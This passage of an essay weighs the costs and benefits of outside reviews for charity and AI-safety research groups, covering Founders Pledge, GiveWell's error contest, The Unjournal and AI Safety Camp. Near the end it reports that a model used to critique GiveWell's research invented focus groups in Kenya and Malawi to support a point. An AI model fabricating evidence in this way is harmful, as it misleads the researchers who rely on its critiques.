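If five people worked on the team, the four reviews took 1,600 hours and cost $240,000 at $150 an hour. The reviews would justify this cost if just $20 million did 1.2% more good in its new use. But acting on a review can cost more than the review itself. GiveWell's staff spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before, and GiveWell spent $900,000 on outside surveys of water programmes. These figures also rely on GiveWell's own estimates of what it would otherwise have done.

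Few research groups control nearly as much money. If a group with a $2 million budget redirected the same share of it, about 11%, it would move $220,000, and that money would have to do 9% more good to cover the cost of a $20,000 review. GiveWell applies similar reasoning to its own research, and has not paid for new surveys of vitamin A deficiency because they are expensive compared with the grants they could inform in each country.

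### The dispute over Founders Pledge

A user on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Founders Pledge should get independent experts to check its charity recommendations. The user had found no in-depth outside review of its estimates for the Clean Air Task Force, a climate charity that Founders Pledge thought could prevent a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions for less than a dollar. An expert who found a mistake would help donors move their money, and one who confirmed the estimate would persuade sceptical donors to give. The review would cost $16,000, based on four weeks of work at $100 an hour.

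The user first thought that tens or hundreds of millions of dollars depended on these recommendations. A commenter doubted this, and a staff member at Founders Pledge explained that many members had pledged money they would have only after selling their companies. The user then revised the guess to about $4 million a year. The case for a review still holds at that figure. If a good review made the money 20% more valuable, the gain would be worth $800,000, and a 2% chance of that gain would cover the review's cost. The commenter also thought the user had underestimated the price, but if the price doubled, a 4% chance would be enough.

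The staff member, who led the climate work, had spent more than 40 hours reviewing the original climate report as an outsider before joining Founders Pledge, and many other experts had advised on it. He said Founders Pledge could not simply hire an expert to evaluate charities that try to change policy, because there was no agreed method for doing so. He also said the recommendation rested on several kinds of evidence rather than one estimate. These are good reasons to expect a less definite answer from a reviewer, but a specialist could still test the main assumptions.

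A researcher at the Happier Lives Institute reviewed several other reports for Founders Pledge. He checked their main assumptions and calculations but did not go back to the studies they cited. His comments were notes in the margins of a draft, and making them clear to the public would have taken much more work. At the Institute's request, academics also wrote full reviews of some of its own research, more or less as a favour. The Institute offered to show these reviews to donors, but none asked to see them.

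He also thought it was odd to tell donors not to take a group's word for its work, but to trust an academic the group had chosen and paid. Such a review would be unlikely to convince people who already doubted the group. The user still expected most people to take a favourable review as a good sign, while conceding that it might not be one.

The researcher was probably right about persuading sceptics, but a paid reviewer can still find mistakes. A group that corrects them benefits even if no donor reads the review. When deciding whether to commission a review, a group should therefore give most weight to the errors it expects the reviewer to find, and little or no weight to reassuring donors unless someone else picks the reviewer.

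The user also suggested offering a few thousand dollars to anyone who found an important mistake. The researcher thought that running such a contest would take too much of a small organisation's time. GiveWell ran one in 2022 and received 49 entries. It awarded $99,500 in prizes and gave another $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute for the earlier critique of deworming that had inspired the contest. GiveWell thought that critique would have influenced $2–8 million of funding. It expected one of the two winning entries to change its estimate for a water programme by 5–10%, but did not expect the contest to change which charities it recommended. One of its researchers read all the entries and listed 100 suggestions. Some described things GiveWell already did, from which it concluded that readers could not follow its spreadsheets. A small AI safety group would probably attract far fewer entries.

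### Other ways to spend the money

A group could instead spend $20,000 on outside evaluations of 11 of its papers. The Unjournal estimates that each extra evaluation costs about $1,700, including $450 for each of two experts and $400 for the person who manages them. The experts spend longer than most journal reviewers, who take a median of four hours per manuscript according to *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey of what peer review costs. The Unjournal costs about $17,000 a month to run, and the $1,700 leaves out most of that. At 20 evaluations a year, the average would be around $10,000 per evaluation.

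The Unjournal's evaluators raised substantial problems with an influential analysis of how many lives clean water saves, and the analysts revised their work. GiveWell, which had put over $145 million into water programmes, told The Unjournal that the suggestions were useful and that it ended up more confident in chlorination. A group whose main doubt is about a particular paper should probably choose this kind of evaluation over a panel review, but it won't learn whether it has the right staff or strategy.

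A commissioned assessment suits questions that need new data, such as what happened to a programme's former participants. AI Safety Camp's organisers didn't have time to do a proper follow-up study, so they paid Arb Research to do one, largely to test their own beliefs. One organiser said the study had found nothing surprising, but it could still have been worth the money because they didn't know that beforehand. The organisers then quoted Arb's estimate of the cost per new researcher in an appeal for funds. One critic objected that the assessment wasn't independent because the camp had commissioned it, an objection the researcher in the Founders Pledge dispute would have predicted.

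An independent evaluator avoids this problem because the reviewed group neither chooses nor pays it. Twenty researcher-days at $67 an hour cost about $11,000, and many donors can use the same report. Giving What We Can asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluations would help them most before it chose its first six. A public report that guides several million dollars of donations can justify far more work than one read only by a director. But an evaluator with little knowledge of AI must leave most technical questions to someone else.

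AI models can now do some of the first reading. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a trial in which models produced at least 15 criticisms of its research in each of six areas. Each report took about 75 minutes of staff time, mostly to sort through the results. About 15% of the criticisms were useful, and by December 2025 GiveWell's informal impression was that this had risen to about 30%. One model invented focus groups in Kenya and Malawi to support a reasonable worry that free chlorine might discourage officials from building water pipes. The models helped most in areas that GiveWell had studied least. In a reply to *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem*, GiveWell said it has since built a better system in which several AI agents play different critics. Models have improved a lot since the trial, so a group that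 pays a panel without first getting an AI review is probably wasting the panel's time.

For about $4,000, the $300,000 group could get an AI critique of its plans, two paper evaluations at The Unjournal's price, and a day of staff interviews by an experienced manager. This would be less likely than a full panel to find a serious problem, and the manager would have to know what to ask.
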